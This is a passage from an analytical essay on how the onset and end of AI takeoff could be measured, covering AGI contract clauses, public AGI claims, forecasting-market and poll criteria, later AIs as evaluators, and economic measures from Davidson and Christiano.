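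In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Then, in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. If so, the two companies tried a profit threshold and a panel of experts, then decided that it was simpler to have an agreement that didn't depend on whether AGI had arrived.

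Public announcements have been less precise than the contract. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. If takeoff started with Huang's statement and ended with Musk's, it would have lasted about two and a half months.

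A threshold would have helped only if it also specified the test conditions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Under a 90% threshold for AGI, Astra would have qualified with the second software but not with the first.

Outsiders have less to gain from an announcement. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus write their criteria in advance, so nobody can move the endpoint to suit the result. But the criteria may turn out to describe the wrong thing. Manifold, a site where users bet on questions that other users write, has a market on whether this will happen to Metaculus's question about general AI. It resolves "yes" if a system meets Metaculus's criteria but the market's author would find it absurd to call that system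 AGI. If the author is unsure, a poll of a few AI safety researchers may decide.

Another Manifold market depends on monthly polls in which users vote separately on whether AGI exists and whether superintelligence does. The polls define neither term, except that the system needn't be able to act in the physical world. The market resolves "yes" if a majority votes that superintelligence exists no later than six months after the first majority vote that AGI does. When the market opened, a third of voters already believed that AGI existed.

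Using polls avoids committing to a definition that may look foolish in five years. But polls measure opinion, which can change after a popular product launch or a frightening news story even if AI capabilities have not changed. Counting the first majority also tends to make the date too early. Suppose that support for "superintelligence exists" rises by two percentage points a month, and that each poll has 100 randomly chosen voters. About half the time, chance alone would produce a majority before true support reached 50%.

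### Asking a later AI

A more capable AI might be a better judge than any of these. It could test old systems on problems that people couldn't grade, and perhaps establish that, for example, a model from March 2032 was the first to pass the endpoint. The idea is attractive because people wouldn't have to solve the evaluation problem in time, as long as they kept good records for the later AI to use.

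AI already does a modest version of this job. In the Manifold market *AI Singularity (props)*, an AI searches the web for official claims by companies such as OpenAI that they have achieved AGI. The AI only has to find an announcement, and anyone who doubts the result can check it.

A verdict on superintelligence would be much harder to check. If people can't judge the old system, they probably can't judge the newer one that is evaluating it either. The two may also share weaknesses, particularly if the same company built both, and the newer system would then overlook the errors those weaknesses cause. People could ask several independently developed AIs for verdicts, along with evidence that people can check, such as tasks at which the old system failed. Such failures could show that the old system was not yet superintelligent, but a lack of failures would prove much less. Any verdict would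 come after the endpoint, perhaps by years.

### Measuring effects instead

Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds, knows of no very principled way to choose the start and end of takeoff. He defines both by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires.

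This replaces a judgment about intelligence with many ordinary business decisions. A law firm, for example, only needs to know whether AI can prepare its contracts at a reasonable price, not how AI compares with a genius or an imaginary humanity.

Davidson acknowledges that the share would still be hard to measure. The list of tasks changes as the economy does, and the share depends on how much each task is allowed to cost. It is also harder to observe what companies could do within a year than what they have done. If researchers measured actual use instead, takeoff would look much longer. Davidson has guessed that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He expects actual use to take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, assuming that AI does what people want.

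For our purposes, the main drawback is that the share can't exceed 100%. It reaches 100% when AI can replace all human cognitive work, which resembles the headcount version of the civilization endpoint. A system that could only just do this would score the same as one a thousand times more capable. The share is more useful as a warning. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that could perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, because such AI would increase software research effort more than tenfold.

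Economic output has no such ceiling. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, roughly the recent rate, output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Statistics offices already publish output figures, and they can measure output without understanding AI.

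But economic output may be a poor measure of how intelligent the systems are. Suppose that every project takes five months of thinking and five months of building. Even if AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the economy would complete projects only twice as fast, whether the AI was slightly better than the best engineers or far beyond all of humanity. Output could also double several times without superintelligence if billions of human-level systems were put to work. And a company might build a superintelligence but keep it in the laboratory, where it would barely affect output.

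Combining effects with expert opinion doesn't solve this. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* counts a takeoff as fast only if, within six months of AGI, superintelligence both arrives and causes major disruption. If a careful developer built a superintelligence one month after AGI but tested it for a year before releasing it, the takeoff wouldn't count as fast.

Christiano's measure also takes time to confirm. If world output doubled over the four years from the beginning of 2032, statisticians couldn't confirm it until 2036. By then, an AI that had passed the best humans in 2033 would have been at work for three years.
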